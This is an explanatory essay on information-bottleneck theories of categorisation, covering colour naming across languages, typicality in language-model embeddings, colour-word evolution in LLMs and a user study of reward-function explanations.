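The blur strongly affects which categories are efficient. Suppose four equally common shades run from green to blue, and a language has two words, each covering two shades. A speaker who sees a shade at either end assigns 80% probability to that shade and 20% to its neighbour. A speaker who sees a middle shade assigns it 60% and each neighbour 20%.

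| How the two words divide the shades | I(X;T), bits | I(T;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.15 |

The best vocabulary groups neighbouring shades, as people do. Without the blur, all three vocabularies would carry 1 bit about the colour, so the objective would rate them equally. Class labels have no such blur and treat every wrong answer as equally wrong, whereas a listener who pictures a neighbouring shade is nearly right.

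### How close real languages come

Zaslavsky and colleagues used data from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and from a study of American English that used the same chips. For each language, they calculated how often speakers used each word for each chip, and used these frequencies to calculate I(X;T) and I(T;Y). To find the theoretical limit, they computed the best artificial vocabulary at different values of β. As β rises, the best vocabulary goes from one word for all the colours to a separate word for each chip, and the number of distinguishable categories changes in steps.

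They then found the β at which each language came closest to the limit, and divided the remaining gap in the objective by β to express it as lost information about the colour. The average gap was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under a rival theory that measures complexity by the number of commonly used colour words. The languages also divided the colours much as the artificial vocabularies did. On a scale where 0 means identical categories, the average distance was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the rival theory. Changing β alone produced artificial vocabularies resembling quite different languages.

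The theory also helps explain why speakers often give the same colour chip different names. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues argue in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018) that such soft boundaries can be efficient. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the analysis to household containers and animals.

One objection is that the calculation depends on how often speakers need to talk about each colour, which Zaslavsky and colleagues did not measure directly. They estimated it from the naming data, so the same data helped set the standard they were judged by. They guarded against this by making the estimate from four fifths of the languages and testing it on the rest, in rotation, which gave the figure of 0.18. This rules out tuning to individual languages but not a mistake that affects all of them. Need is also hard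 to separate from perception. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need*, found that the structure of colour perception could explain why languages describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones, a pattern other researchers had attributed to need.

A more serious objection is that efficient categories need not resemble human ones. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) compares real languages with randomly generated vocabularies, whose categories are Gaussian clouds in colour space. The random vocabularies often came closer to the theoretical limit of efficiency than real languages did, although some were unlike any human system. The paper argues that human-like vocabularies emerge more reliably when each generation must both learn its words from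 the previous one and use them to communicate.

Artificial neural networks can also learn to name colours efficiently. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a game in which one had to identify a colour from the other's message. The networks' codes balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do. This depended on the networks sending discrete symbols, like words.

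### Language models and the typical bird

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a very different conclusion about human categories. They compared more than 40 language models with data from three psychology studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. Participants in those studies had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

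Shani and colleagues compared human categories with groups of embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words. They took embeddings from the input layer, where each token has a fixed embedding, and from later layers, after the model had processed a phrase such as "This is a robin." They grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard method that tries to minimise the average squared distance between each embedding and the centre of its group. They then scored how well these groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

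The best layer of each model scored about 0.55 on average, so the models broadly agreed with people on which items belong together. BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. For the input layer, the main text gives an average of about 0.45, but none of the language models in the paper's detailed results scores above 0.29 on any of the three data sets. Agreement at that layer may therefore be much weaker than the main text suggests.

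To test for typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". They then correlated this closeness with people's ratings. The table gives some of the correlations for the input layer.

| Model | Rosch, 1973 (48 items) | Rosch, 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
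| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP's text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most of the large text-generating models scored below 0.2. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored much higher. The layers that best separated the categories usually reflected typicality even less well than the input layer did.

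### What "more efficient than people" means

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress more efficiently than people. Their measure, for a set of items X divided into groups C, is

L = I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from its group's centre)

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. The second, distortion, is low when a group's members have similar embeddings. Here β multiplies distortion and is set to 1. In all the paper's comparisons, the groups found from the models' embeddings had a lower L than the human categories.

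A small example shows why this result is hard to interpret. Suppose a model's embeddings lie on a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 6, salmon at 7 and trout at 8. Perhaps the penguin is near the fish because texts often mention penguins swimming. People group the penguin with the other birds, while k-means with two clusters groups it with the fish.

| Grouping | I(X;C), bits | Distortion | L |
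|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and fish | 0.97 | 4.23 | 5.20 |
| Penguin with the fish | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

Both groupings compress the five items by the same amount. The second has a lower L only because it fits the model's distances better, and k-means selected it for that fit. Human categories have no embeddings of their own, so their distortion also has to be calculated from a model's distances. They might score badly on this measure simply because the position of penguins in the model's embedding space doesn't match people's idea of a bird.

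Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, L, has no outside target Y, and use similarity within each group instead. The colour study tested whether a word helps a listener reconstruct what the speaker meant. A category can be efficient for that purpose and still look wasteful when measured by distances in a model, so the two studies are compatible even though their summaries seem to contradict each other. Across 13 models, L had no significant correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

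The typicality result is stronger because it compares the models directly with people's ratings, but it concerns only distances between embeddings, not everything a model knows. A model uses the same input-layer embedding of "penguin" in every sentence about penguins, and later layers can combine its numbers in ways that a simple distance doesn't capture, just as a linear probe can miss a feature that a more flexible one finds. Word2Vec outperforms Llama 3.1 70B but is unlikely to understand birds better, which suggests that the test depends heavily on how a model arranges its embeddings. Asking the models to rate the birds would have tested what they know more directly, although it would not have shown how they represent it.

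### Asking language models to name colours

In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tested behaviour by showing 39 language models the 330 colour chips, as numerical colour codes or as images, and asking them to choose the best English colour word for each from a fixed list. The colour categories of Google's Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close to both those of American English and the theoretical limit on efficiency. Many other models did not, and some used simpler systems than English speakers do. Two models that failed to match English had categories resembling those of other languages in the World Color Survey.

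The models could have learned English colour words from their training text, so Imel and Zaslavsky ran a second experiment with invented words. They first assigned the words to the chips at random. A model saw a small sample of these assignments and labelled all 330 chips. A sample of its labels became the examples for the next round, much as each generation of children learns from the last. Psychologists had already run this experiment with people, whose vocabularies became more regular and efficient over 13 rounds.

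The models' vocabularies also moved close to the theoretical limit, usually in about four rounds. Gemini's covered the same range of complexity as human languages, while those of Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up simpler. Imel and Zaslavsky then rotated the finished vocabularies around the colour wheel, which keeps the shapes of the categories but moves their boundaries. This made Gemini's vocabularies less efficient and less like human ones, so the positions of the boundaries mattered. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

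Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a bias towards efficient categories and aren't merely imitating their training data. The prompts called the numbers "features" and didn't mention colour, but a model could have recognised them as sRGB, a format that is common online. When the researchers gave the same colour chips as CIELAB coordinates in the English test, every model struggled. Another test used circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. Gemini had difficulty with the raw numbers, but when the researchers used images instead, the vocabularies became more orderly over the rounds. The bias may therefore depend on the model having already learned to interpret its inputs.

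Studies of models that handle images also report mixed results. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree well with people on typical colours but much less on others. The models converged on 21 common terms, compared with the 11 basic ones in studies of people, and sometimes named the same colour differently depending on the object. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models related to CLIP on the colours people associate with 100 words. Many models were further from the human consensus than individual people usually are, and their uncertainty didn't match the spread of people's answers.

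### Abstractions for people to use

Even if efficient categories resemble human ones, they may not help people understand an AI system. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) tested this in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* by explaining reward functions to people. A reward function specifies how many points an automated agent gets in each situation. In one task, every square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1. In some grids the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in others it was random.

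The researchers used a bottleneck to merge squares into regions, with the square as X, the region as T and the reward as Y. Participants saw the result as a heat map with one to eight regions. To vary an explanation's quality separately from its complexity, they also made maps with the wrong target, such as a square's horizontal position. That target divided the grid into vertical strips, giving maps that could be just as complex but held less information about the reward. In a second task, each colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained, and the wrong target was the amount of red.

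Fifty-one people took part in the grid task and 47 in the colour task, and the analysis included 45 from each. Participants ranked squares or colours by reward and chose a path to collect as much reward as possible. They also answered six standard questions about mental workload. The table shows rank correlations, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant. Distortion is the average squared error in predicting the reward from the map.

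| Task | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and choice of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83* | −0.68* | 0.53* |
| Grid, gradual rewards | −0.97* | −0.63* | 0.23 |
| Colours, gradual rewards | −0.47* | Weak | 0.24 |
| Colours, uneven rewards | −0.40* | Weak | 0.18 |

People understood the rewards better when the map predicted those rewards better, at least when they had to rank them. Complexity was significantly linked to workload in only one of the four cases, but the link became significant in both tasks when Sanneman and colleagues combined the data and allowed for differences between participants. Each extra bit of complexity then went with a workload score 34 points higher in the grid task and 39 points higher in the colour task. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that choosing paths was harder in the colour task because people had to transfer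 what they had learned from the heat map to a separate grid.

The study is good evidence that people can use abstractions from a bottleneck, and that abstractions with more bits of complexity take more effort to use. The ranking result is less surprising, since people can't tell which of two squares is worth more when the map merges them. People also didn't need to recognise the regions as familiar categories. In the random grid, a region might consist of scattered squares with similar rewards, but the heat map showed people exactly which squares it contained and roughly what they were worth. The units of a neural network don't come with a key like this. Sanneman and colleagues also knew the full reward function in advance, so they didn't have to discover what a trained model had learned.

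### The target has to resemble what people need

The colour study and the user study both suggest that compression produces useful categories only if the target and the inputs resemble what people need to tell apart. The vertical strips were no harder to see than the other regions, but they marked a distinction that the participants weren't trying to make.

The same inputs can also produce very different categories under another target. Suppose a banana is green, yellow or brown, and the target is whether it is ready to eat. Green and brown bananas both get the answer "no", so the best code groups them together and leaves yellow on its own. No common colour word covers green and brown but leaves out yellow. People use colour words for paint, eyes and traffic lights as well as fruit, so a listener needs to know roughly what the colour looks like. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal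 Deterministic Information Bottleneck* tried a broader version of this problem, compressing the average colours of objects in photographs to predict which of 91 classes each object belonged to. It had only some success in finding the colour classes of natural languages.

The inputs determine which differences the code can treat as small. Zaslavsky and colleagues built human colour vision into the model through the distances in CIELAB and the width of the blur. For a listener who could see ultraviolet light, the same objective could separate two flowers that look identical to people.

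An ordinary image classifier meets neither part of the condition. Its labels don't reflect how alike the classes are, and its input images contain patterns that people can't see. Further training on people's judgments of similarity can bring its categories closer to theirs, as it may have done for DINOv2. Even if the categories matched perfectly, someone would still have to work out which unit represents which concept.

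The condition is also much harder to meet outside colour. Psychologists have measured how well people can distinguish colours, and linguists have recorded how speakers of more than a hundred languages name them. For chest X-rays, a comparable model would require data on which findings radiologists tend to confuse, how often each finding occurs, and what the doctor reading the report needs to picture.
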